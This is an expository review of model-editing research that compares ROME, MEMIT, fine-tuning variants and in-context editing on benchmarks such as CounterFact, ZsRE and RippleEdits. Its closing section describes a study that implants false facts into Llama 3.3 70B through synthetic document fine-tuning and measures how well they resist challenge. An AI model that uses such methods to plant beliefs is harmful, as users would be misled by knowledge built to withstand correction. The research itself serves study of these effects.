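Papers usually combine the three scores in their harmonic mean. An editor with 98.8 for edit success, 93.6 for generalization and 72.0 for locality gets

$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{98.8} + \frac{1}{93.6} + \frac{1}{72.0}} \approx 86.5,$$

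compared with an ordinary average of 88.1. The harmonic mean contains no measure of whether the model still writes readable text. After 10,000 edits with FT-W, GPT-J scored 67.6 on this mean, while a separate measure of variety in its wording fell from 622 to 294, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues call a complete failure of generation.

### Does locating a fact show where to edit it?

It seems obvious that changing a fact should work best in the layer that stores it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this fact by fact. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew and used ROME to edit each one at nine different layers. They scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability it achieved:

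$$\frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}.$$

Many facts appeared to be stored outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and MEMIT normally edit. Some had their strongest traces in layers 1 to 3, others in layers 16 to 20. ROME could still change them. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last.

Hase and colleagues then used linear regression to predict edit success. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%. At layer 6, edits were slightly less successful where the tracing effect was stronger (correlation −0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was close to zero.

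ROME succeeded nearly everywhere, which left little variation for tracing to explain, and much of the 94.7% probably comes from the failures at the last layer. Hase and colleagues' other experiments are therefore more informative. They repeated the test with MEMIT and with capped fine-tuning of one layer and of five adjacent layers. They also changed the task, for example to erasing a fact by lowering the probability of the true answer, which is close to unlearning. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. This left more for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Results were similar for rewordings, neighboring facts, GPT-2 XL and ZsRE.

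Tracing helped most in an artificial task that copied the conditions of tracing, where the researchers added noise to the subject and trained the model to give the correct answer anyway. Even then, the tracing effect explained only about an additional 3% of the variance in fine-tuning success.

Meng and colleagues' 2022 paper already contains one defense of causal tracing, the conjecture that any middle layer could store any fact equally well. If so, the exact layer at which a fact appears shouldn't matter for editing, which would explain the later result. Hase and colleagues consider a similar explanation but find it surprising, because later layers depend on receiving the right input from earlier ones. Meng and colleagues cite earlier work for the claim that exchanging layers changes little, while Hase and colleagues cite earlier work for the claim that it greatly damages a model. Even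 if the conjecture preserves the theory of storage, it doesn't make tracing useful for choosing a layer to edit.

Another defense of tracing is that it identifies good layers to edit on average, if not for each fact. When Meng and colleagues tried ROME at every layer of GPT-2 XL, generalization peaked at layer 18, in the middle of the range their average traces had identified. Hase and colleagues don't dispute that the usual layers work well. But researchers can find a good layer without tracing by trying the edit at each one, and an average pattern across one model's layers is weak evidence that edits work there because the facts are stored there.

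Hase and colleagues defend part of the method. Tracing pointed to the last token of the subject, and ROME does work better there than at other tokens. They argue that tracing shows where a model carries information during a computation, which is a separate question from where to intervene. They also caution that they tested only two models, of at most 6 billion parameters, on short English statements of fact.

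A successful edit is therefore weak evidence of where the model stored the fact. *But is it really in Rome*, a LessWrong forum post, describes several limitations of ROME's edits and warns against inferring too much from the edits, though its author hopes they can still add some confidence to a causal trace. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information from other layers. If so, ROME may suppress the old fact without removing it, as plain fine-tuning may.

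Researchers comparing locate-then-edit methods with fine-tuning should therefore tune the layer separately for each method. Fixing FT-L or FT-M at the layer chosen for ROME gives ROME an advantage that causal tracing doesn't justify.

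## Does fine-tuning edit facts as well as specialized editors?

Fine-tuning got much of its poor reputation as an editor from comparisons that the developers of ROME and MEMIT ran in 2022. In the largest of these, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues made 10,000 edits to GPT-J from each benchmark. Their fine-tuning baseline was FT-W, which trains one layer with weight decay. They also tested MEND, which trains a second network in advance to turn an edit's gradient into a better weight change. The table gives edit success, generalization, locality and an overall score, which is the harmonic mean of the three.

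| Editor | ZsRE | Score | CounterFact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched GPT-J | 26.4 / 25.8 / 27.0 | 26.4 | 15.2 / 17.7 / 83.5 | 22.4 |
| MEND | 19.4 / 18.6 / 22.4 | 20.0 | 15.7 / 18.5 / 83.0 | 23.1 |
| ROME | 21.0 / 19.6 / 0.9 | 2.6 | 50.2 / 50.4 / 50.2 | 50.3 |
| FT-W | 69.6 / 64.8 / 24.1 | 42.1 | 99.4 / 77.0 / 46.9 | 67.6 |
| MEMIT | 96.7 / 89.7 / 26.6 | 50.8 | 98.9 / 88.6 / 73.7 | 85.8 |

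MEMIT did best on both benchmarks. FT-W changed nearly every CounterFact fact, but it also changed many neighboring facts and left the model unable to write normal text. FT-W still beat the other two specialized editors, ROME and MEND. On ZsRE, ROME and MEND both left the model giving fewer of the desired answers than it had before editing.

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues suggest that FT-W did better because it applied its objective only once. ROME made the 10,000 edits one after another, whereas FT-W trained on all of them together. (MEND also processed the edits together, so its failure needs another explanation.)

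*K-Edit* (Markowitz, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2025) reports results for the same editors, again on GPT-J and CounterFact edits. Fine-tuning (FT-W) scored well below ROME with one edit at a time (64.4 against 91.9) but above it with 1,000 edits (71.1 against 60.3), where MEMIT led with 90.5. However, FT-W again ruined the model's writing.

FT-W wasn't a strong form of fine-tuning either. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues trained layer 21 because it had worked best for single edits, and they chose not to try other layers for 10,000 edits.

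### Changing what the model trains on

Gangadhar and Stratos (2024), in *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning*, repeated the 10,000-edit test on GPT-J and changed only the loss and the training data. Plain fine-tuning trains on every word of a sentence such as "TextEdit, a product of Nintendo". They trained only on the answer, "Nintendo", and added two further sets of examples:

$$\min_\theta\; -\sum_{(x,y)\,\in\, E\,\cup\, P\,\cup\, R} \log \pi_\theta(y|x).$$

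The set $E$ contains the edits. $P$ contains the edit prompts with random text in front, which Gangadhar and Stratos call pseudo-paraphrases, and $R$ contains facts that the edits should not change. The model trained on 360,000 examples, with 15 pseudo-paraphrases and 20 other facts for each edit.

The table adds these changes one at a time. Fluency is the measure of variety in wording, on which the untouched model scores 622.4.

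| Training | ZsRE score | CounterFact score | CounterFact locality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sentences | 44.8 | 52.8 | 36.8 | 626.1 |
| Answers only | 58.3 | 54.3 | 34.7 | 563.6 |
| Plus pseudo-paraphrases | 56.1 | 63.7 | 38.0 | 550.7 |
| Plus other facts | 62.0 | 86.5 | 72.0 | 352.0 |
| MEMIT | 50.8 | 85.8 | 73.7 | 619.9 |

On CounterFact, most of the gain comes from the last addition. The other facts serve as a retain set does in unlearning, and without them fine-tuning has no examples of what to leave unchanged. MEMIT's formula has always included comparable information, in the form of statistics about old facts. Earlier comparisons therefore compared editors that had information about what to preserve with a baseline that had none, or only a general limit on its weights.

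But the new baseline has the advantage of training on facts in the same form as the test questions. Gangadhar and Stratos drew the other facts from the benchmark's training split, excluding every fact used for evaluation, whereas MEMIT's statistics come from ordinary Wikipedia text. To see whether a specialized editor would benefit from the same data, they added such facts to SWEA⊕OS, which alters the representations of subject names. Its CounterFact score stayed at 91.2, already higher than the new baseline's 86.5. They explain that an editor that recognizes the edited subject has little need for examples of other subjects. They didn't try this with MEMIT.

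Fine-tuning's lead over MEMIT on ZsRE overstates its advantage as an editor. Fine-tuning reached a locality of 35.6, compared with 27.0 for the untouched model, so it had improved the answers to unrelated questions. Training on answers alone had already raised locality to 32.9. The model had presumably learned how ZsRE questions are meant to be answered, which is useful but unrelated to preserving other facts. With MEMIT's locality, fine-tuning would have scored 51.8, only one point higher than MEMIT.

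The changes that raised the CounterFact score also damaged the model's writing, leaving its fluency at 352, close to FT-W's 294. Gangadhar and Stratos mostly repaired the damage by adding ordinary language-model training on random Wikipedia articles, with a weight of 0.1. Fluency rose to 609.2, and the CounterFact score fell only to 84.8.

A second measure of writing, consistency, suggests that the repair was incomplete. It compares what the model writes about an edited subject with reference text that fits the new fact. If an edit moves a company's product to Nintendo, for example, free text about the product should begin to resemble text about Nintendo products. MEMIT raised consistency from the unedited model's 29.4 to 40.1, while fine-tuning with the Wikipedia text reached only 29.2. The fine-tuned model gives the new answer when prompted for it, but apparently doesn't use the new fact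 when it writes freely.

For single edits, Gangadhar and Stratos used GPT-2 XL and replaced the random other facts with the 15 most similar to the edited one. Fine-tuning scored higher than ROME on ZsRE (51.4 to 47.9) but lower on CounterFact (83.1 to 89.2), where its consistency was 15.2 against ROME's 41.9. ROME therefore remained the better choice for changing one fact, the task it was designed for.

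The main experiment used LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices instead of the model's own weights. Directly training only layers 3 to 5 of GPT-J raised the 10,000-edit CounterFact score from 86.5 to 91.1, with locality at 80.2. Gangadhar and Stratos took these layers from MEMIT, so this fine-tuning baseline benefited from a choice made for a specialized editor. On GPT-2 XL, dropping LoRA alone raised the score from 85.4 to 86.9, so the choice of layers probably explains most of the larger gain on GPT-J.

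Fine-tuning still took more compute than MEMIT. Training on 360,000 examples took 2 to 2.5 hours on eight GPUs, or 16 to 20 GPU-hours, while MEMIT took 7.4 hours on one GPU. On 1,266 facts that had recently changed in the real world, fine-tuning with the extra examples scored 68.5, barely above MEMIT's 67.3.

### Training on all the edits in every pass

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, found a different fault in the baselines. Ordinary fine-tuning makes several passes, or epochs, over the whole dataset, and each step averages the gradients of a small batch of examples. The fine-tuning baselines in model-editing code trained on one edit until the model had memorized it, then moved to the next and never returned. Yang and colleagues call this depth-first training, and the ordinary procedure breadth-first.

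One experiment compared the two procedures on 1,000 ZsRE edits with everything else fixed, including a batch size of one. Breadth-first training raised FT-M's edit success from 75.3% to 99.7% on Llama-3-8B and from 41.1% to 100% on Mistral-7B. On Llama, it also raised FT-M's generalization from 67.2% to 91.8% and the edit success of AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA, from 3.8% to 90.5%.

To see which edits were lost in depth-first training, Yang and colleagues divided the 1,000 edits into five groups. After depth-first training on all five in order, the model retained 96% of the last group but only 51% of the first, because later edits had overwritten earlier ones. After breadth-first training, it retained between 97% and 99% of each group.

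FT-L scored at or near zero under both procedures on all three models. Yang and colleagues attribute this to its loss, which they say trains only the last token of the answer. This differs from the earlier description, but under either one FT-L never trains the model to generate an answer token by token, as their test required. Gangadhar and Stratos list FT-L at 92.3% edit success on single ZsRE edits under a more lenient measure, so its low scores here are partly due to the stricter test and the larger number of edits.

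Breadth-first training with a batch size of one badly damaged the models' general ability, which Yang and colleagues measure by average accuracy on five tests, including MMLU and grade-school mathematics. Llama's average fell from 57.3% to 39.3% after FT-M's breadth-first run, though the depth-first run had lowered it further, to 28.3%. Larger batches greatly reduced the damage, presumably because averaging over many edits cancels changes that suit only one of them, but they also slightly reduced generalization.

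### Which weights to train

Yang and colleagues tried every layer instead of reusing the one from ROME. Within each layer, they trained either all the weights, the attention module, the whole MLP, or one of the two MLP matrices that expand and shrink the hidden state. These five options across Llama-3-8B's 32 layers gave 160 locations, and they tested each in a separate run on 1,000 ZsRE edits.

Fine-tuning at nearly every location in the model gave almost perfect edit success, in line with Hase and colleagues. Edits generalized best when training changed early layers, around layers 3 to 8, and when it changed a whole MLP or a whole layer. The model kept more of its general ability when training changed later layers and when it changed a single matrix.

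Yang and colleagues prioritized general ability, reasoning that extra training data can improve generalization afterwards. They chose the second MLP matrix in layer 22 for Llama and in layer 6 for Qwen2.5-7B, and all of layer 23 for Mistral. They call the method LocFT-BF, for localized fine-tuning with a breadth-first pipeline. It is a form of constrained fine-tuning that restricts only which weights may change.

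They then tested it with 3,000 edits against six specialized editors. Three are locate-then-edit methods: MEMIT, AlphaEdit and RECT, which keeps only the largest relative weight changes. WISE stores edits in a separate memory. RLEdit trains a network to predict weight changes, as MEND does, and UltraEdit calculates them with simple linear algebra. The table gives edit success, generalization and general ability on ZsRE, in percent. It omits RECT and WISE, which got fewer than 16% of the edits right on every model.

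| Editor | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | – / – / 57.3 | – / – / 44.8 | – / – / 58.5 |
| MEMIT | 26.2 / 23.3 / 25.7 | 24.3 / 19.6 / 18.1 | 39.6 / 32.1 / 47.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 64.5 / 40.6 / 54.7 | 3.3 / 3.0 / 15.1 | 2.7 / 2.3 / 16.3 |
| RLEdit | 66.7 / 59.4 / 57.4 | 26.1 / 19.5 / 21.3 | 54.6 / 47.6 / 60.7 |
| UltraEdit | 34.9 / 22.7 / 55.9 | 40.4 / 23.4 / 44.2 | 40.1 / 19.8 / 59.3 |
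| LocFT-BF | 99.0 / 75.8 / 57.0 | 98.9 / 49.6 / 42.7 | 98.9 / 74.4 / 59.1 |

LocFT-BF also had the highest edit success on CounterFact and on WikiBigEdit, a set of real facts from Wikipedia. Across all nine combinations of model and dataset, it led the next best editor by an average of 33.7 percentage points. It took less than a second per edit, while MEMIT and AlphaEdit took about 9 to 14 seconds.

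Some of this lead may come from tuning. Yang and colleagues searched for the best location for their own method, LocFT-BF, on each model, but left the other methods at their published settings apart from batch size. AlphaEdit worked on Llama but collapsed on the other two models, possibly because its settings did not suit them. Yang and colleagues also used ZsRE edits to choose LocFT-BF's locations, although the same locations worked on the other datasets.

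Full fine-tuning changes every weight, so comparing it with LocFT-BF shows the effect of choosing which weights to change. Full fine-tuning generalized better on every dataset and model, reaching 95% on CounterFact with Llama. But it lowered Llama's general ability from 57.3% to 31.5% and Mistral's from 44.8% to 15.6%. Yang and colleagues conclude that it is too destructive to use. That seems right for these two models, but less so for Qwen, whose general ability dropped only to 53.5% on CounterFact and hardly changed on the other datasets.

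A larger test applied 100,000 ZsRE edits to Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. LocFT-BF maintained nearly perfect edit success and preserved the models' general ability, though generalization declined. RLEdit and UltraEdit, the only other methods considered suitable for this test, sharply degraded the models beyond 20,000 edits.

They also made 1,000 edits to Qwen models of up to 72 billion parameters. A full search for the best location would have taken too much compute, so they used either the same layer number as in the 7B model or the layer at the same relative depth. With either choice, edit success was at least 98.6%, but generalization fell from 83.4% on the 7B model to between 65% and 70% on the two largest. When they made 100,000 edits to the 72B model, edit success was 99.8% and generalization was 57.6%. General ability was 62.5%, down from 64.8% before editing.

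### Do the edits arrive together?

Yang and colleagues call the task lifelong editing, in which new facts keep arriving and the model must retain the old ones. But LocFT-BF had all 3,000 edits from the start and revisited each one in every epoch, while the other methods applied them in sequence. This gave LocFT-BF an important advantage in the comparison, the same one FT-W had over ROME in 2022.

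Sequential editing puts MEMIT at the greatest disadvantage, because it was designed to write thousands of facts at once. It got 96.7% of 10,000 ZsRE edits right in a single batch on GPT-J, but only 26.2% of 3,000 in sequence on Llama. The models and scoring also differ, so the gap can't be attributed to sequential editing alone. Giving MEMIT all 3,000 edits at once would help separate these effects.

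Yang and colleagues reply that edits rarely arrive strictly one at a time in practice. If they do, the operator can add each new edit to the stored ones and fine-tune again on all of them, or wait for a small batch to accumulate. Yang and colleagues consider both options feasible because the fine-tuning is so lightweight.

The first option can require more computation than it seems. At the 0.27 seconds per edit that Yang and colleagues measured on Llama, training on 3,000 edits takes about 13 minutes. Retraining after every new edit, as the collection grows from 1 to 3,000, would take about 14 days. Retraining after every 100 edits would reduce this to a manageable three and a half hours. The operator must also keep every past edit, which UltraEdit doesn't require. Yang and colleagues propose these procedures without testing them, so their results don't show how well repeated rounds of fine-tuning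 would preserve the model.

Whether this matters depends on how the edits arrive. Someone correcting a chatbot's errors as users report them has a stream of edits. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues demonstrated MEMIT on a batch of edits, the results of the November 2022 elections in the United States, which changed many officeholders on one day. Training on all the edits together is the obvious approach for such a batch, and the comparison with sequential editors is weak evidence about which method is better.

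### Generalization on CounterFact

LocFT-BF had the best generalization in six of the nine combinations. Two of the three exceptions were on CounterFact, where it scored 11.8% to MEMIT's 40.9% on Qwen and 33.2% to MEMIT's 48.5% on Llama, but led 39.5% to 28.2% on Mistral.

CounterFact's rewordings are often the original prompt with an irrelevant sentence in front. MEMIT and AlphaEdit train on prompts with random prefixes, which are very similar to these rewordings, while LocFT-BF was trained only on the bare prompt. When Yang and colleagues trained it with five random prefixes per edit, its generalization rose to 50.9% on Llama, 49.7% on Mistral and 44.9% on Qwen, ahead of MEMIT on all three. General ability hardly changed. The shortfall therefore came from the training data, as Gangadhar and Stratos had found with their pseudo-paraphrases.

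Small software details had nearly as large an effect. When Yang and colleagues also ran LocFT-BF without prefixes in LlamaFactory, a popular fine-tuning library, generalization on Qwen was 41.8% instead of 11.8%. That 30-point difference is larger than many of the gaps between methods. The researchers suspect it comes from details such as whether the loss averages over tokens or over examples.

### What happens to neighboring facts

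Fine-tuning's main weakness in the early comparisons was locality, which measures whether an edit leaves neighboring facts unchanged. Yang and colleagues don't report it. They measure general ability instead, which they consider a more direct and rigorous test of damage. That test detects a model that can no longer do arithmetic, but a model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris could wrongly place other Seattle landmarks there too and still do well on MMLU. LocFT-BF's training includes no examples of neighboring facts that should stay the same. The missing locality results are a serious gap in the evidence, because fine-tuning without such examples had a CounterFact locality of 38% in Gangadhar and Stratos's experiment.

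Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, measured this kind of damage for plain fine-tuning. They used EVOKE, a benchmark of false edits, such as making Steve Jobs the founder of Microsoft. The benchmark tests whether the new answer also turns up in response to other questions. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. Its middle columns show how often the new answer was more probable than the correct one, first for the same question about other subjects and then for other questions about the same subject.

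| Editor | Edit success (%) | Other subjects (%) | Other questions (%) | Combined questions (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 6.0 | 10.4 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 92.2 | 88.2 | 17.8 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 15.5 | 57.4 | 55.0 |
| MEMIT | 100.0 | 18.3 | 72.9 | 52.0 |

Fine-tuning made the model tend to name Steve Jobs as the founder of almost any company. ROME and MEMIT mostly avoided this, though they also spread the new answer to unrelated questions about Microsoft. All three methods scored 100% on edit success, so that metric does not show the difference.

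The last column covers questions that combine the edited fact with another one. For example, after an edit that makes Keir Starmer prime minister, the model should be able to name the prime minister's spouse. Ye and colleagues asked the models these questions as a chatbot user would and had another language model grade the answers. Fine-tuning did much worse than ROME and MEMIT on Llama. The gap was smaller on the newer Qwen3.5-9B, where fine-tuning scored 49.6, ROME 65.8 and MEMIT 60.8. The K-Edit paper reports a similar ranking for GPT-J on another set of combined questions, where FT-W answered 1.6% correctly, ROME 7.6% and MEMIT 8.1%.

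These experiments don't include LocFT-BF or fine-tuning with examples of other facts. Adding such examples nearly doubled locality in Gangadhar and Stratos's experiments, so it would probably help here too. Until someone tests this, the evidence favors specialized editors when related facts matter.

Ye and colleagues found that specialized editors can also perform worse because of unsuitable settings. Most locate-then-edit methods inherit a learning rate of 0.5 for the step that searches for the new hidden state. With the rate lowered to 0.01, plain MEMIT outperformed MEMIT-LTI, a version with three added constraints against overfitting, on every measure.

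### Fine-tuning in the editing papers of 2026

Papers from 2026 have begun to treat fine-tuning as a serious competitor, and some new editors are forms of fine-tuning. *CrispEdit* (2026) fine-tunes five MLP matrices but removes from each step the part that would most change the model's behavior on Wikipedia text, a constraint broadly similar to AlphaEdit's. In its comparison on Llama-3-8B, which included LocFT-BF as a baseline, CrispEdit had the best editing results and preserved nearly all general ability, while plain fine-tuning and MEMIT both degraded the model substantially. *KLOD* (2026) uses LocFT-BF's training pipeline with an objective meant to preserve locality, which Yang and colleagues had not measured. Its tests hold the layer, learning rate and number of epochs fixed, so they compare only the objectives.

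*AnyEdit++* (2026) describes FT-UKE, a fine-tuning editor, as already strong on edits longer than a short answer, such as a passage of code or a poem. Dividing the text at better points improved FT-UKE further.

Some papers still use weaker baselines. *LOKI* (2026) compares its editor with fine-tuning a single MLP layer on the answer tokens, which is essentially FT-M. *Towards Effective Model Editing for LLM Personalization* (2025) includes FT-L alongside FT-M, LoRA and ROME. With identical breadth-first training on the same 1,000 ZsRE edits, FT-L scored 0% and FT-M scored 99.7%, so a claim of beating fine-tuning means little without knowing which version was used and how the edits were fed to it.

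## Does stating a fact in the prompt work as well as editing it in?

All the editors compared so far change the weights. In-context editing leaves them unchanged and puts the new fact before the question, for example "The prime minister of the United Kingdom is Keir Starmer. Who is the prime minister's spouse?" It resembles the instruction to act ignorant, except that the prompt also supplies the answer the operator wants.

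A weight editor replaces the weights $\theta$ with new weights $\theta'$ so that $\pi_{\theta'}(y^*|x)$, the probability of the new answer $y^*$ to the question $x$, is high. In-context editing keeps $\theta$ and relies on

$$\pi_\theta(y^*|f, C, x),$$

where $f$ is the new fact and $C$ an optional set of solved examples, called demonstrations. Deleting $f$ and $C$ from the prompt undoes the edit. The fact can also take any form, whereas MEMIT needs a statement with a fixed structure, a difference that *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) gives as an advantage of the in-context approach.

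### Showing the model which answers to change

An early systematic test came from Zheng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Can We Edit Factual Knowledge by In-Context Learning?* Their method, IKE (in-context knowledge editing), puts 32 demonstrations before the new fact and the question. Each demonstration contains a made-up new fact, a prompt and the right response to it, and there are three kinds:

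- A copy demonstration repeats the new fact's own prompt and gives the new answer.
- An update demonstration rewords the prompt and still gives the new answer.
- A retain demonstration asks about something else and gives the original answer.

The demonstrations come from CounterFact records outside the test set. They are the records closest in meaning to the edit, as measured by a small language model, with the closest one placed last.

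The table gives CounterFact results in percent, with the usual harmonic mean as the score. OPT is an open model from Meta with 175 billion parameters.

| Model and editor | Edit success | Generalization | Locality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, untouched | 16.2 | 15.9 | 83.2 | 22.0 |
| GPT-J, fine-tuning | 99.9 | 96.4 | 11.9 | 28.7 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 100 | 99.6 | 78.5 | 91.5 |
| GPT-J, fact alone in the prompt | 99.7 | 91.0 | 37.9 | 63.3 |
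| GPT-J, IKE | 100 | 95.2 | 77.0 | 89.6 |
| OPT, fact alone in the prompt | 99.6 | 94.1 | 32.3 | 58.1 |
| OPT, IKE | 100 | 98.8 | 85.1 | 94.1 |

IKE came within two points of ROME on GPT-J without changing a weight. The bare fact did much worse, mainly because of locality. A model that has just read that the Space Needle is in Paris tends to place other Seattle landmarks there too. (The fine-tuning row is the plain kind, with early stopping and no examples of facts to keep, so it says little about fine-tuning in general.)

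The retain demonstrations prevent most of this. When Zheng and colleagues left them out, locality fell from 77.0% to 11.5%, lower than with the bare fact alone, because the remaining demonstrations all taught the model to give the new answer. Leaving out the update demonstrations lowered generalization to 73.8%, and leaving out the copy demonstrations made little difference. Choosing the demonstrations at random lowered locality to 45.0%.

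Like the extra training examples that Gangadhar and Stratos gave to fine-tuning, these demonstrations have the advantage of coming from the benchmark and having the same form as its test questions. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that real facts and questions vary more. They also claim a 30-point gain over ROME in locality, but this is on a second measure, the average amount by which the true answer's probability exceeds the new answer's on neighboring prompts. IKE scored 35.2 on it and ROME 5.0, but the untouched model scored only 7.4, so IKE had made the true answers more probable than before the edit. This is probably because the retain demonstrations often contain the same answer as the neighboring prompts. On the usual measure of locality, ROME was slightly ahead.

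Prompting can also change a model's answers to unrelated questions, even though it leaves the weights unchanged. In a later run of IKE on ZsRE with Llama-2-7B, *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports 0.996 for edit success and 0.992 for generalization, but only 0.641 for locality. Much of the later work on in-context editing concerns the choice of demonstrations. *Dynamic Retriever for In-Context Knowledge Editing via Policy Optimization* (2025) describes an edit on which IKE answered the original prompt correctly but failed on a rewording, until a trained retriever picked more relevant retain examples. In *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a retriever rewarded mainly for edit success discarded every retain example, and the model then failed to preserve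 an unrelated fact.

An in-context edit also suppresses the old answer less. Zheng and colleagues counted an original fact as forgotten if its probability fell by more than half, which happened for 99.3% of facts after ROME and 50.5% after IKE. Operators want this forgetting when they correct an error, but it can do harm when they update a fact, since the model should still be able to name the prime minister of 2023.

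However, the prompt has limited room, and GPT-2 XL could not fit even the 32 demonstrations for a single edit. Newer models accept far longer prompts, but an operator with thousands of edits would not want to send them all with every question. Zheng and colleagues suggest storing the edits outside the model and retrieving the relevant one for each query. Retrieval has the same difficulty that filters have with long lists, because the system must identify which stored fact a question involves.

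### The consequences of an edit

If Keir Starmer is prime minister, other answers should change as well. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a benchmark, RippleEdits, to test this. One of their edits gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. They then check six things:

- Logical generalization: Carminowe's sibling is now Prince.
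- Composition with the new answer: the professions of Prince's siblings now include Carminowe's.
- Composition through another subject: the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince, now include Carminowe.
- Aliases: the edit also holds for "Prince Roger Nelson".
- Preservation: Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling.
- Other relations: Prince's mother is still the same person.

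Cohen and colleagues compared MEND, ROME and MEMIT with a one-line prompt that begins "Imagine that" and states the new fact, with no demonstrations. The test data contain 2,000 facts newly added to Wikidata, an open database, 1,000 false edits about randomly chosen subjects, and 1,000 false edits about popular ones.

On the two models tested with both ROME and the prompt, the prompt did much better. The table gives percent accuracy for the random subjects.

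| Model | Editor | Logical generalization | Other relations | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | ROME | 54.3 | 38.9 | 48.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | Prompt | 71.1 | 69.6 | 82.5 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | ROME | 61.6 | 50.7 | 58.3 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | Prompt | 78.6 | 61.9 | 81.0 |

Over all three groups of facts, stating the fact in the prompt scored an average of 29 points higher than ROME on LLaMA and more than 10 points higher on GPT-NeoX. But on the recent facts, GPT-NeoX answered 54.3% of the first kind of composed question correctly after ROME and 29.0% with the prompt. In a sample of 200 wrong answers from LLaMA, 71% of those with the prompt were answers such as "unknown", compared with 45% of those after ROME. ROME more often led to a false answer or unrelated text.

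A plausible reason the prompt does better is that ROME optimizes the answer to one kind of question, while the model can use a sentence in the prompt to answer any question. It can combine that sentence with other knowledge, as it can with any other information in a text.

The comparison favors the prompt in one respect, because Cohen and colleagues scored each method only on the edits it had made successfully. The sets of edits therefore differed between methods, and failed edits didn't lower a method's score. They left out the prompt's results for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J because at most 20% of the edits were usable, whereas the weight editors had plenty of usable edits on those models. The prompt apparently seldom made the two older models write the new answer. Zheng and colleagues reported 99.7% edit success for stating the bare fact in GPT-J's prompt, but an edit succeeds on CounterFact if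 the new answer is merely more probable than the old one.

RippleEdits also doesn't test whether other subjects keep their answers, which is where the bare fact did badly on CounterFact. The two results are therefore compatible. A model applies a fact in its prompt widely, to questions where it belongs and to some where it doesn't. Both studies date from 2023 and compared prompting with editing methods from 2022, on models that are now old. Cohen and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA nearly matched GPT-3 when both were given the same prompt, so a larger model alone doesn't guarantee better results.

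### Twenty-four false facts in a 70-billion-parameter model

A more demanding comparison appeared in 2025. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, asked how deeply a model believes an implanted fact, by which they mean how closely the fact behaves like one learned in pretraining. They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, into Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. The facts fall into four grades of plausibility:

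- Events after the model's training data end, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025.
- False versions of events the training data do cover, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022.
- Subtle technical falsehoods, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air.
- Egregious falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

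Each fact comes with a several-paragraph description of a world in which it is true, including supporting evidence and consequences. All three methods use this description.

For prompting, Slocum and colleagues had Claude 4.5 Sonnet write 20 system prompts (standing instructions placed before the conversation) to be as convincing as possible. They kept the one that worked best in a separate test, in which they showed the model the true and false descriptions and asked which was more likely. The second method was AlphaEdit, which adds new facts by changing the weights in directions that hardly affect the facts to be preserved.

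The third, synthetic document fine-tuning, is ordinary fine-tuning on a large dataset. A language model writes and then revises 40,000 documents that treat the fact as true, such as news articles, textbook chapters and academic papers. The model under test is trained on these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages, using LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the model and which Gangadhar and Stratos also used. The documents average about 500 tokens, or about 20 million tokens per fact. Generating them cost about $80 per fact with one commercial model and $16 with a cheaper one.

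The first test measures whether the model uses the fact when the question doesn't mention it. One false fact is that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. For example, the researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, to describe temperature-related safety rules in commercial bakeries, and to estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment. Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each response fitted the false fact or the true one, and ambiguous responses didn't count.

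The second test challenges the fact. One version adds the statement "You were just finetuned on something false" to the question about cakes and asks the model to answer from common sense and first principles. In another, the model has to find the errors in a text that assumes the false fact. In a third, a second language model argues against the fact in a four-turn conversation.

For the third test, Slocum and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier, on the model's hidden states to tell true statements from false ones on general knowledge. They then applied it to multiple-choice questions about the implanted fact. For the cake fact, a question might be about the usual baking temperature, answered once with 350°F and once with 450°F. The implant succeeds on this test if the probe classifies the false answer as true and the true answer as false.

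### Prompting works until someone objects

Prompting did about as well as document training on the first test. Models given either treatment used most of the false facts in their code, advice and estimates, though they used the egregious ones less often. AlphaEdit did poorly, often establishing one aspect of a fact without the rest.

Of the two successful methods, document training held up better under pressure than prompting. Prompted models mostly reverted to the true fact when told to reason from first principles, and they often abandoned the false one in the debate. Document training was only slightly less effective under either test, except on egregious facts, and the trained models sometimes argued back with supporting details from the false description. Even so, a model trained to accept the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to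 criticize a text that claimed it.

Reasoning for longer didn't help the trained models recover the truth. The researchers let document-trained versions of Qwen3-32B reason for up to about 1,200 tokens and told them to look for contradictions. The share of answers that followed the false fact hardly changed, and the model switched between the true and false versions of the fact in at most 10% of the reasoning traces.

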